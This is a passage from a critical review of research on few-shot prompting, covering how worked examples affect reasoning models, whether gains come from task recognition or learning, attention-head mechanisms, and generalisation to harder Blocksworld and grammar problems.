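| Qwen3-14B, copied from the first example | 67.0 | 70.6 |

With 128 examples, the two models scored 1.3 and 2.5 points higher when the reasoning matched the question. The scores are consistent with a test of 479 problems, so the differences would be 6 and 12 problems. For comparison, reordering 128 solutions on number theory problems made Qwen3-8B's score vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

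Most of Qwen3-8B's improvement did not depend on matching reasoning. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised its score by 9.4 points with the right reasoning and 8.1 with the copied reasoning. Qwen3-14B kept about half its gain with the copied reasoning. The larger model may well have learned something from the steps, but the questions and final answers, or a longer prompt, account for much of the rise.

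The comparison also starts at 16 examples, with no zero-shot score, so the first 16 solutions might have lowered accuracy and the rest might only have made up the loss. The improvement was not steady either. On geometry, Qwen3-14B stayed between 65 and 66 per cent up to 64 examples, then rose by 8 points at 128. On DetectiveQA, it fell from 76.0 to 72.7 per cent.

Chung and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning. With 128 examples in the prompt, this lowered Qwen3-14B's geometry score from 73.1 to 65.8. They see the drop as a sign that a model needs extended reasoning to use the solutions. But a reasoning model would probably score lower on geometry without extended reasoning even if the prompt contained no examples.

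Their other experiments suggest that worked solutions help a model most when it wrote them itself, even if they reach wrong answers. With 16 geometry examples, Llama-3.1-8B scored 23.6 per cent using MATH's correct solutions and 35.6 per cent using its own solutions that had reached wrong answers. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 58.4 and 61.1 per cent. Chung and colleagues argue that a model can follow its own reasoning more easily. Familiar examples may also have made answers easier to extract, especially Llama's.

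Solutions by a stronger model sometimes helped more than the model's own and sometimes less. On number theory, Qwen3-8B scored 86.3 per cent with 16 solutions by Qwen3-14B and 83.6 per cent with 16 of its own. With 128 solutions, it did much better with its own, scoring 88.5 per cent rather than 81.2.

Order mattered as well. Chung and colleagues represented each example by a list of numbers, e, that reflects its content. A sequence of examples then traces a path, and the sharpness of the turn at example i is

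θᵢ = angle between (eᵢ − eᵢ₋₁) and (eᵢ₊₁ − eᵢ)

Paths with gentler turns tended to have higher accuracy (a correlation of −0.55 between turning and accuracy). Rearranging 64 geometry solutions into a smoother path raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75.4 to 80.8 per cent, but with 128 solutions, rearranging changed it by only 0.2 points. The paper compares a smooth path to a textbook that introduces ideas gradually. But sensitivity to order isn't in itself evidence of learning, since GPT-3 was just as sensitive to the order of two labelled film reviews.

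All of these test questions came from the same benchmarks as the examples. Stechly and colleagues found that the benefit of worked solutions in planning problems can fade when the test problems are larger than the examples.

### Few-shot prompts for reasoning models

In January 2025, DeepSeek's researchers reported that few-shot prompts lowered DeepSeek-R1's performance, and they evaluated it without examples. This may be because benchmark solutions written for older models are worse than those a reasoning model writes unaided.

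*From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving five smaller reasoning models long solutions by DeepSeek-R1 as examples. For each test question, the researchers chose the examples with the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000. Accuracy still fell. On AIME 2025, 30 hard competition problems, it dropped by roughly 6 to 16 per cent with one example and by up to 35 per cent with three. On GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, it dropped by 1 to 5 per cent with one example and 4 to 8 per cent with three. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so an unfamiliar style probably didn't cause the drops.

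Wang and colleagues blame the similarity between the example and the new question, which they say leads the model to treat the two as the same and copy steps that don't apply. But their illustration is weaker than they suggest. The model had to arrange the digits 1 to 8 into a number divisible by 22, and it borrowed from the example the idea that two groups of digits each add up to 18. This step is correct, although they call it a misapplied shortcut, and the model's mistake was to leave out the rest of the solution. Divisibility by 11 requires the sums of the digits in odd and even positions to differ by a multiple of 11. Since all the digits add up to 36, the difference must be even, and it can't exceed 16, so it must be zero and each group must add up to 18.

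Other evidence supports the suspicion about similar questions. Chung and colleagues found that choosing the most similar examples improved classification of bank customers' queries but hurt performance on geometry, number theory and DetectiveQA, where even the least similar examples did better. Two geometry problems can share most of their words but need different methods. So Wang and colleagues' way of choosing examples may have made the harm larger than it would be with an ordinary fixed prompt.

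They recovered the loss by having the model compare the two problems, extract advice from the worked solution, and then solve the new problem without seeing that solution. On AIME, this raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 42.0 per cent with no examples to 48.0 per cent. But the procedure uses more computation, and taking the most common answer from three attempts without examples gave 46.7 per cent, a difference of less than half a problem.

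Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, found, by contrast, that worked solutions can help reasoning models. On AIME 2024, five worked solutions raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score from 10.0 to 43.3 per cent, and one raised it to 56.7 per cent. Most of the models they tested also improved on easier mathematics.

Ge and colleagues' zero-shot scores look far too low. They report 6.7 per cent on AIME 2024 for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 42.0 per cent on AIME 2025 in Wang and colleagues' tests. Their zero-shot prompt was just "Question:", the problem and "Answer:". On MATH, many outputs contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning. On AIME, the 32-billion model produced an average of 414 phrases such as "Wait" per problem, which suggests that it often got stuck in a loop. With five examples, the average fell to 2.6. The examples apparently made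 up for a prompt that had stopped the models from working normally, though Ge and colleagues think they cured a tendency to overthink. A fair test would start from a zero-shot prompt on which the models work properly.

A later version of DeepSeek-R1 also got worse with examples in *Absurd World* (2026), which tests reasoning in altered versions of real-world situations. The model solved every problem without examples and between 88 and 98 per cent with them, depending on the alteration. Because its score without examples was already perfect, the test couldn't have shown a benefit from adding them.

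### Developers' advice and the newest models

Developers' prompting guides give different advice about examples. Wang and colleagues reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's guide for its reasoning models recommended against chain-of-thought prompts. At that time, the guide also suggested starting without examples and adding a few if the output had to meet complex requirements. Google's 2025 guide for Gemini advised users always to include examples, and Anthropic's for Claude recommended three to five.

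Some of this disagreement is probably only apparent. Google and Anthropic were giving advice for all sorts of tasks, and an example is often the quickest way to show the desired layout or tone. OpenAI's warning was about telling a model how to think when it already reasons before answering. A company could follow both sets of advice by showing the model a finished report without the reasoning behind it. The guides also offer users advice rather than measurements of how examples affect reasoning.

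Few published measurements cover the newest models. The most recent closed model in these studies is GPT-5.2, which is no longer OpenAI's newest. In Chung and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of worked solutions from 16 to 128 kept its geometry score at about 76 per cent and raised its number theory score from 89.6 to 91.5 per cent. Its DetectiveQA score rose from 80.5 to 85.7 per cent, a gain of about eight questions. There is no zero-shot score to compare these with.

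*TextReasoningBench* (2026) does compare GPT-5.2 with and without examples, but on sorting texts into categories. When the model reasoned step by step, four examples raised its F1 score from 86.7 to 88.1 on AG News and from 95.3 to 96.2 on film reviews. The gains were somewhat larger on subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm, where examples can show how the people who labelled the data judged borderline cases.

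## Examine how the model reached its answer

A score doesn't show which method produced the answers. Suppose a model can solve a set of problems either by applying a formula it knows or by estimating from the examples. Its accuracy is then

accuracy = (share solved by formula × accuracy of formula) + (share estimated × accuracy of estimates)

Suppose adding examples makes the model switch from using a formula to estimating on a fifth of the questions. If the formula is right 90 per cent of the time and the estimates 50 per cent, accuracy falls by 8 points. If the model gets a detail of the formula wrong, so that the formula is also right only half the time, accuracy stays the same. If the estimates are more accurate than the formula, accuracy rises. A researcher has to look at the model's working as well as its answers to find out which of these happened.

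### Science problems that need a known formula

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* with 60 problems, 12 each from biology, chemistry, economics, physics and geoscience. In each problem, the model has to work out hidden quantities from measurements and put them into a textbook formula. For instance, it has to find the surrounding temperature and the rate of cooling from temperature readings of a cooling object, then calculate when the object will reach 30°C.

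GPT-5.2 attempted each problem 50 times with no examples and 50 times with ten, with new numbers each time. The examples paired measurements with correct answers and showed no working. The same formula generated them, so nothing in them contradicted what the model knew. GPT-4o then sorted the written solutions into three groups: those that derived the answer from a known formula, those that fitted a pattern to numbers, and hybrids that used a formula but took some of its values from the examples. These are the results in per cent:

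| Field | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, 10 examples | Formula only, no examples | Formula only, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3 | 72.7 | 100.0 | 80.3 |
| Chemistry | 66.0 | 59.8 | 91.8 | 81.3 |
| Physics | 85.0 | 85.2 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Biology | 71.2 | 72.5 | 87.8 | 74.7 |
| Geoscience | 55.3 | 68.7 | 85.7 | 65.7 |

With examples in the prompt, accuracy fell by 15.7 points in economics and rose by 13.3 in geoscience, although overall it changed little, from 73.2 to 71.8 per cent. Solutions that relied only on the formula became rarer in all five fields. Jang and colleagues call this shift knowledge displacement.

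They repeated the comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3. Accuracy fell by 6 to 10 points in economics and rose by 10 to 18 in geoscience. They report only accuracy for these models, so we can only infer that their method changed. A few problems account for much of the effect in GPT-5.2. Without the two most extreme problems in each field, its loss in economics is 9.2 points and its gain in geoscience is 4.6.

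### Two solutions compared

One of the economics problems uses Cournot's model, in which two firms each decide how much to sell and the price depends on the total. With demand P = a − bQ and a cost of c per unit, total sales Q and the consumer surplus (what buyers gain by paying less than they would have been willing to) are

Q = 2(a − c)/3b = 66.7

surplus = ½(a − P)Q = 2(a − c)²/9b = 1481.5

Without examples, GPT-5.2 derived this correctly. With ten examples it still derived Q, but then looked for examples with similar sales. It found a surplus of 1216.5 at Q = 60 and 1706.5 at Q = 70, and drew a straight line between them:

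1216.5 + 0.67 × 490.0 = 1544.8

The result is 4 per cent too high, mainly because the model estimated the surplus from markets with different demand, and less because it used a straight line. Since a − P equals bQ, the surplus is ½bQ², which puts b at about 0.667 in the question but 0.676 and 0.697 in the two examples. If all three markets had shared the same b, a straight line would have given about 1489. Across the 50 attempts at this problem, accuracy fell from 100 to 74 per cent.

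On a geoscience problem, by contrast, examples raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 26 to 100 per cent. The problem asks for the new fall time of a particle sinking at constant speed after a "depth shift". Without examples, the model subtracted the shift from the depth H and got 66.61, when it should have added the shift and got 197.73. With examples, it scaled the fall time by (H + shift)/H and answered correctly.

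At constant speed, the fall time is proportional to the depth, so that ratio is the physical law, although Jang and colleagues describe the correct answer as pattern-fitting with no physics in it. The examples seem to have supplied the meaning of "depth shift", much as examples could supply a film site's rule about complaints. That is useful to learn from a prompt, even if it adds nothing to the model's knowledge of sediment.

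The geoscience totals suggest that this was not an isolated case. Of 600 attempts, the number that used only the formula and got the right answer barely changed, from about 278 to 282, while the number that got it wrong that way fell from 236 to 112. Jang and colleagues say that the model stops using its formula whether or not the formula would have worked, and in economics the number of correct formula-only solutions did fall, from 530 to 377. In geoscience, however, the formula-only solutions that disappeared were, on balance, incorrect.

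### How far to trust the shift in method

Two people labelled 100 of the solutions, and GPT-4o agreed with them on 96. The categories are a bigger problem than the labelling. A hybrid solution takes values from the examples, so it can hardly occur when there are none, and some of the decline in "formula only" follows from this definition. In economics, 106 of the 118 solutions that left the "formula only" group were hybrids. If hybrids count as using the formula, its use falls only from 100 to 98 per cent in economics and from 87 to 81 per cent in geoscience.

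That count is too generous because the interpolated Cournot answer would pass. Jang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge whether each solution used the correct law, and the share that did fell by 6 to 20 points in every field. This is better evidence of a real shift, although humans checked only the three-way sorting.

The prompts differed in more than the examples. Both asked for step-by-step reasoning at the top, but the zero-shot prompt repeated the request at the end, while the ten-example prompt ended with "-> Answer=", which invites a bare number. Several results suggest that this mattered:

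- In economics, accuracy also fell among the solutions that still used only the formula, from 88.3 to 78.2 per cent. If the other solutions would otherwise have had average accuracy, this accounts for about half the total loss.
- A single example lowered the economics score to 76.4 per cent, about three quarters of the full drop, though one point gives a model nothing to interpolate between.
- Naming the right formula above the examples did not help in economics, where the score was 67.9 per cent. Having the model state the formula before it saw the examples gave 75.4.

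If the examples had only kept the model from recalling the formula, the last two prompts should have reversed more of the drop. Those prompts also ended with "-> Answer=", so the layout may have caused part of it. Running both conditions again with the same closing line would show how much.

It would also help to replace the examples with ten lines of irrelevant text, because some of the examples' apparent effect may come from adding any text at all. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment on six language models in which, in over 60 per cent of cases, adding a passage to a question made the models disregard an answer they had learned, whether or not the passage was relevant.

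Jang and colleagues did check whether the lack of working in the examples was to blame. They replaced the bare answers with full worked solutions, either to the same problem or to sibling problems from the same field:

| Examples in the prompt | Economics | Geoscience |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3 | 55.3 |
| Same problem, answers only | 72.7 | 68.7 |
| Sibling problems, worked solutions | 77.5 | 66.9 |
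| Same problem, worked solutions | 99.7 | 98.6 |

They conclude from the sibling solutions that displacement persists even when the examples contain reasoning. But they report only accuracy for this control, the measure they warn against, and the sibling solutions changed the problem as well as adding steps.

They dismiss the near-perfect scores in the last row as copying a procedure, but the worked solutions must have supplied a method, or at least an interpretation of the question, that GPT-5.2 had not been using. The model had failed one of the 12 economics problems in every attempt, both with no examples and with ten examples that gave only answers. If it had kept failing that problem, its average could not have exceeded 91.7 per cent.

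A more basic problem is that written reasoning may not reflect how the model computed its answer. A model could estimate a number from the examples and then write out a derivation, or derive the number and then describe an estimate. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a check that doesn't rely on written solutions. In three open models with 7 or 8 billion weights, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of the answer given by a straight-line fit to the ten examples. Adding the examples typically multiplied the probability of the fitted answer by between 4 and 17, and reduced that of the correct answer to between a fifth and two fifths of what it had been. So the examples do make these models more likely to give a fitted answer, but the models are far smaller than GPT-5.2.

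Another experiment replaced the scientific vocabulary with invented words but kept the mathematics. Zero-shot accuracy fell to between 3 and 14 per cent, and ten examples raised it to between 22 and 40 per cent. Jang and colleagues take this to mean that the model recognises formulas from keywords rather than reasoning its way to them. That interpretation is harsh, because an economist given the same numbers under invented names wouldn't know which law applied either. The result does show that examples can help a lot when the wording doesn't identify the task.

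### Examples that fit two rules at once

The choice of test question can also reveal a model's method, with no written reasoning to interpret. The examples have to fit two rules equally well, and the question has to separate them. In this invented prompt, every favourable review ends with an exclamation mark and every unfavourable one with a full stop:

```
Review: What a joy from start to finish!
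Label: 1

Review: The jokes fell flat.
Label: 0

Review: Take the whole family to see it!
Label: 1

Review: I left before the end.
Label: 0

Review: A dull, clumsy mess!
Label:
```

A model that relies on sentiment answers 0, and one that relies on punctuation answers 1. A second question, such as "A quiet, lovely film.", guards against a model that simply prefers one label, because sentiment now gives 1 and punctuation gives 0. Both models would score 100 per cent on test reviews that follow the same pattern as the examples.

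Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built such prompts from 16 examples and asked 1,200 questions on which the rules disagreed. They compared the largest GPT-3 base model with text-davinci-002, its instruction-tuned relative. In two of their experiments, sentiment coincided with either the kind of review (film or restaurant) or the closing punctuation. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model followed the rule that competed with sentiment:

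| Prompt | Kind of review, base | Kind of review, tuned | Punctuation, base | Punctuation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every example fits both rules | 43.9 | 7.6 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Half the examples contradict sentiment | 99.7 | 99.3 | 26.9 | 2.0 |
| An instruction states the competing rule | 22.4 | 98.9 | 2.0 | about 15 |
| Each example explains its label by the competing rule | 74.2 | 73.6 | 31.4 | 49.5 |

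When the prompt didn't indicate which rule to use, the tuned model nearly always sorted by sentiment. Eight examples that contradicted sentiment made it sort by kind of review instead, but had almost no effect when the competing rule was punctuation. Even when an instruction explicitly stated the punctuation rule, the tuned model followed it only about 15 per cent of the time. So it probably had trouble applying that rule, as well as a habit of judging sentiment.

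The preference for meaning did not hold on every task. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Si and colleagues used examples in which the answer matched the kind of document the sentences came from. The base model answered according to the kind of document on 88.5 per cent of the questions, and the tuned model did so on 34.1 per cent. A base model that did well on such examples would seem to have learned about logical inference when it had mostly learned to tell government reports from fiction or telephone calls.

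In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted the misleading feature themselves. They gave GPT-2 and OPT models four labelled texts and added either a neutral word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one of the labels. They then added the same word or sentence to test texts with the opposite label. OPT-13B's accuracy on film reviews fell from 96.0 per cent to 75.4 per cent with the word and to 62.3 per cent with the sentence.

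Adding the words only to the examples, or only to the test texts, usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points. The large drops therefore occurred because the model had learned an unintended rule from the examples, one that linked the planted words to the label.

Tang and colleagues also say that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, but their results only partly support this. With the planted word, the smallest GPT-2's score hardly dropped, but it was near chance to begin with. On product reviews with the planted sentence, the largest OPT model lost 35 points, while the smaller ones lost between 49 and 59.

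### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

The shortcut was strongest when the planted words came at the end of the text, close to the label. That would make sense if some part of the model copies whatever followed a repeated passage last time. Language models do contain such parts, called induction heads. They are a kind of attention head, a component that passes information from earlier tokens to the current one. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head raises the probability of B. When a few-shot prompt ends with "Label:", the head can raise the probability of the labels that followed "Label:" earlier in the prompt.

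*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that induction heads contribute heavily to in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. If so, much of the effect of examples would come from copying.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a different mechanism. They gave models prompts with ten examples of a simple task, such as turning a word into its opposite, and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, which usually made the model fail, and put one head's average output back in. The rise in the probability of the right answer measured how much that head told the model about the task:

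effect of head = p(right answer | shuffled examples, head restored) − p(right answer | shuffled examples)

Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects and called the sum the task's function vector. They then added this vector to the model's internal state while the model read a word without any examples. On six tasks, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent for Llama 2 70B and from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent for the smaller GPT-J, counting only questions that the models could answer with ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed a phrase such as "The word 'x', means", the vector for opposites made it produce the opposite of x about half the time.

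This is probably the most direct evidence for task recognition. The vector is an average over many prompts, so it can't contain the opposite of one particular new word. The model must have learned that opposite already and needed the vector only to identify the task. The vector also carried more than the answer format, because Todd and colleagues could not rebuild a working version from the output words it favoured.

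*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Yin and Steinhardt disabled selected heads by replacing their output with an average over many tasks, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in the prompt. Disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Disabling induction heads also reduced it, but mostly because a few heads do both jobs. When they left the strongest function-vector heads in place, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

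They attribute the earlier conclusion mainly to the measure it relied on, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter for that, but predicting later tokens better isn't the same as answering a question after ten examples. Copying still seems to have a role in training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads.

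Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for separate attention heads behind the two processes Pan and colleagues distinguished. Recognition heads push the model towards the set of label words, and learning heads push it towards the right label in that set. On seven classification datasets, disabling the top 3 per cent of recognition heads cut the share of answers that were permitted labels from nearly 100 per cent to about 20. Disabling the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 per cent, but most answers were still permitted labels. Induction heads behaved much like recognition heads, so their copying apparently helps the model identify the permitted labels more than it helps the model choose the right one.

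The name "learning heads" is too strong, though. These heads attend mainly to the new question, and a head that favours "positive" for a film review may be using an ability to judge sentiment that the model already had. Better evidence of learning comes from prompts in which Yang and colleagues replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols. Disabling the learning heads still reduced accuracy, so they must help to connect a review with a label whose meaning comes only from the examples.

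Other interventions show that the pairing of inputs and answers does affect the signal. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the function vector of a whole prompt is roughly a weighted sum of one vector per example. They then mixed clear examples with ambiguous ones. In a capitalisation task, for instance, "Rome, Rome" is ambiguous because it also fits copying, but "table, Table" is clear. The heads gave more weight to the clear examples, and more still when each example could draw on the ones before it. This weighting would not be expected if the model only collected the allowed answers.

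A model can also take in more about a rule than its answers show. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave small Pythia models four examples of a rule about two numbers, such as answering A if their sum is above 7. Some attention heads pushed towards the right answer and others pushed against it. Disabling the opposing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points, with the largest gain from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. But in another setting, disabling the helpful heads as well raised accuracy even more, so part of these gains may come from removing a bias towards one label.

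In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from instructions and from examples for the same tasks. Of the 20 most important attention heads for each, only seven were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one, though in some models adding the same one twice did about as well. If a few-shot prompt and its baseline instruction score equally, that therefore doesn't show that the model reached its answers in the same way.

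Nearly all of this evidence comes from short tasks with one-word answers, on small or older models, and the method doesn't always work elsewhere. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples. No one has yet identified which attention heads are responsible for the shift from formula to interpolation. Jang and colleagues say this step is missing from their own work. It would have to start with open models, since outsiders cannot disable heads in GPT-5.2.

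## Test on longer, harder or differently distributed questions

A tester can find out whether a gain from examples persists by keeping the task fixed and changing the questions. On the film benchmark, where any complaint makes a review negative, the examples might be single sentences and the test reviews three pages long. The word "though" might occur in half the examples but hardly any of the test reviews. The test reviews might also move the complaint into a subordinate clause. In arithmetic, the examples might need two operations and the test problems eight. In each case, the same rule must give the right answer for both sets of questions.

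### The transfer ratio

The result can be expressed as a transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = (few-shot − zero-shot, on changed questions) / (few-shot − zero-shot, on questions like the examples)

Each set of questions needs its own zero-shot score. Suppose the examples raise accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent on short reviews and from 50 to 65 per cent on long ones. The ratio of the long-review gain to the short-review gain is 15/20, or 0.75. A tester who ran the zero-shot prompt only on the short reviews would compare 65 with 60 and get 5/20, or 0.25. That ratio is too low because it treats the greater difficulty of long reviews as a failure of the examples. The same mistake can also make the ratio too high. If the changed reviews are easy, with scores of 75 per cent zero-shot and 80 per cent with examples, the ratio is 0.25, but using the baseline from the short reviews would give 1.

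A high ratio doesn't by itself show that the model learned a rule. Examples that only teach a model to answer in one word can help as much on long reviews as on short ones, so a gain from format matching may carry over fully to new questions. The zero-shot prompt should therefore state the expected format. The ratio is also unreliable when the gain on familiar questions is small, or when one set is so easy that scores have no room to rise. With 200 questions in each set, chance can move each gain by about 9 points, so it's best to report all four scores with the ratio.

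### Taller stacks of blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested language models on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle in which a hand moves one block at a time until the blocks form the required stacks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order, so the solver only has to find the bottom block and add the others in turn. The examples in the prompt showed stacks of 2 or 3 blocks, while the test problems asked for stacks of 3 to 20.

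Stechly and colleagues wrote worked solutions that ranged from general to specific. The most general checked before each action that the rules allowed it, which works for any planning problem. A second method took all the stacks apart and then built the goal, which solves any Blocksworld problem. A third covered only the building of one stack from blocks on the table, and the narrowest covered only stacks in alphabetical order. These are the results on 261 single-stack problems, in per cent solved:

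| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Single-stack examples, answers only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Worked solutions for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Worked solutions for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Worked solutions for single stacks | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

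The single-stack solutions raised GPT-4's score by 54 points over the one-sentence instruction. Examples with only answers raised it by 4 points, so most of the gain came from the solution steps.

Stechly and colleagues tested each prompt on the whole class of block-stacking problems it was written for. They found that accuracy dropped drastically with every prompt as the stacks grew, and that the worked solutions did not generalise beyond a handful of blocks. They conclude that the models were matching patterns instead of learning a general procedure.

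The averages suggest that GPT-4 got further than that on single stacks. If the 261 problems were spread evenly over the 18 heights, only about 6 per cent would have three blocks, and a score of 59.3 per cent would be equivalent to solving every problem up to 12 or 13 blocks and none above. So GPT-4 probably learned a procedure that worked on stacks several times as tall as those in the examples, though not on the tallest.

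The method for any Blocksworld problem gave GPT-4 most of the full improvement, and Claude 3 Opus did better with it than with the narrower method. These scores don't support Stechly and colleagues' other claim, that only the most specific prompt came close to the full improvement.

### Slips or the wrong rule

A score that falls as problems get longer has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned a rule that works only for short problems, or it may have the right rule and make mistakes in carrying it out. If a model gets each action right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, then

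accuracy on a problem with n actions = pⁿ

Building a stack of h blocks takes 2(h − 1) actions, because the hand has to pick up and place every block except the bottom one. That makes 4 actions for three blocks and 38 for twenty. A model that gets 98 per cent of its actions right would solve 92 per cent of the three-block problems but only 46 per cent of the twenty-block ones. People make similar slips in long additions, and we don't usually conclude that they fail to understand addition.

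Stechly and colleagues used arithmetic to try to rule out this explanation. The models had to simplify bracketed expressions one operation at a time, with every intermediate result between 1 and 9. Only 118 such operations exist, and each of five models got all of them right. Accuracy still fell quickly as the expressions grew towards 29 operations. Stechly and colleagues infer that the models could carry out the procedure but had not learned it from the examples.

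That inference seems premature, because each step in a long expression also involves finding the innermost bracket and copying everything else correctly, which the 118 isolated sums don't test. A model that made a copying error once every 50 steps would get only 56 per cent of the 29-operation problems right.

On another of their tasks, the errors look more like slips than like a missing rule. GPT-4-Turbo had to join the last letters of the words in a list. When the prompt included worked solutions, its answers for long lists still used the right letters, but in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues take this as evidence that examples change only the style of an answer. But a model that had learned to take each word's last letter and then lost its place in the list would make the same mistakes.

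Much of what faded in these extra tasks had not come from examples in the first place. These are GPT-4-Turbo's scores over all lengths, in per cent:

| Task | Problem only | "Let's think step by step" | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Join the last letters of the words | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 |
| Simplify an expression | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 |
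| The same, after being told that all results are single digits | 45.6 | 42.8 | 69.3 |

In the second and third rows, worked solutions did slightly worse than the instruction alone, so there was no overall gain whose transfer could be tested. On the coin task, performance did generalise to longer problems. With worked solutions, GPT-4-Turbo made no mistakes on problems with up to four steps, and its accuracy fell below 90 per cent only at 31 steps. This may be because keeping track of a coin requires very little work per step.

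### Newer models on the same puzzle

Reasoning models have since solved Blocksworld problems much larger than a stack of 20 blocks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 45 new problems with up to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 3, but GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 35. The best of three conventional planning programs, given half an hour per problem, solved 29.

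All the prompts contained two examples from other kinds of planning problem, and no run left the examples out, so the scores don't show how much they helped. On Blocksworld, the examples probably taught Gemini little. In its written reasoning, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal, the method that Stechly and colleagues had to spell out for GPT-4. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised Blocksworld even after Corrêa and colleagues had replaced every name in the problem with a random string.

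Gemini's failures also look more like occasional slips than the result of a wrong rule, since a rule that worked only for small problems would have failed on all the large ones. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro one solved problem, then asked it to dig blocks out of separate towers and build a new tower from them. The problems required retrieving between 4 and 220 blocks. The model solved about 58 per cent of them, including some with more than 100 blocks to retrieve. When it began to fail, it did so intermittently and still solved other very large problems.

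Bohnet and colleagues also changed the structure of the problems by putting two of the required blocks in each tower. The success rate stayed at about 58 per cent, but the share of problems solved in the fewest possible moves fell from 21 to 10 per cent, and the valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. The model apparently fell back on a cruder method that still worked. (The 21 per cent is hard to reconcile with their statement that Gemini's successful plans on the original problems were always as short as possible.)

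None of this proves that GPT-4 had the right rule in 2024, because the newer models differ from it in their training as well as in how long they can reason. A more informative test would take a single model and vary how much it may write before answering. If its accuracy on tall stacks rose with the limit, lack of computation would be at least part of the problem. On some of the disguised planning problems, even one of the newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used up its whole allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens.

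### Sentences with a different structure

Longer problems nearly always need more work, so when a model fails on them, it is hard to tell whether it hasn't learned the rule or can't do the extra work. Changing the structure of a sentence can test whether the model has learned the rule while adding only a word or two. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) did this with two grammatical tasks in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*.

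In the first task, the model turns a statement into a question. For example, "The dogs near my house have chased the cat" becomes "Have the dogs near my house chased the cat?" (These sentences are invented but have the same structure as the real ones.) The correct rule is to move the main clause's auxiliary verb. Moving the first auxiliary in the sentence gives the same result here, as it did in all eight examples in the prompt. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "The dogs that have seen the fox haven't chased the cat", where the correct rule moves "haven't" and the simpler one moves "have".

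The second task is to change a sentence from the past tense to the present. The verb has to agree with its subject, but in the examples, agreeing with the nearest noun would give the same verb. In "The dog near my houses chased the cat", the correct verb is "chases", but a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun writes "chase".

Mueller and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 families, the newest from 2023. Eight did well on new sentences built like the examples. On the changed sentences, accuracy varied widely from model to model, and model size did not explain the differences.

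Without examples, the models scored badly on the tasks, often changing the tense or giving an answer such as "True". If both zero-shot scores are close to zero, the transfer ratio is roughly the accuracy on changed sentences divided by the accuracy on familiar ones.

These failures are probably not due to a lack of computation, since the changed sentences are hardly longer than the familiar ones. Nothing in the examples showed which rule was right. A model that moved the wrong verb had applied a rule that fit the examples but that English grammar excludes, much like the models that sorted reviews by an unintended feature.

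Adding reasoning steps to the examples did not reliably help. The steps named the subject and main verb either in words or in Python code. On the question task, they tended to raise accuracy on familiar sentences but not on changed ones. On the tense task, steps in words lowered accuracy on both, and steps in code lowered it only on the changed sentences. Someone who tuned a prompt on familiar sentences alone could therefore choose one that transfers worse to changed sentences.

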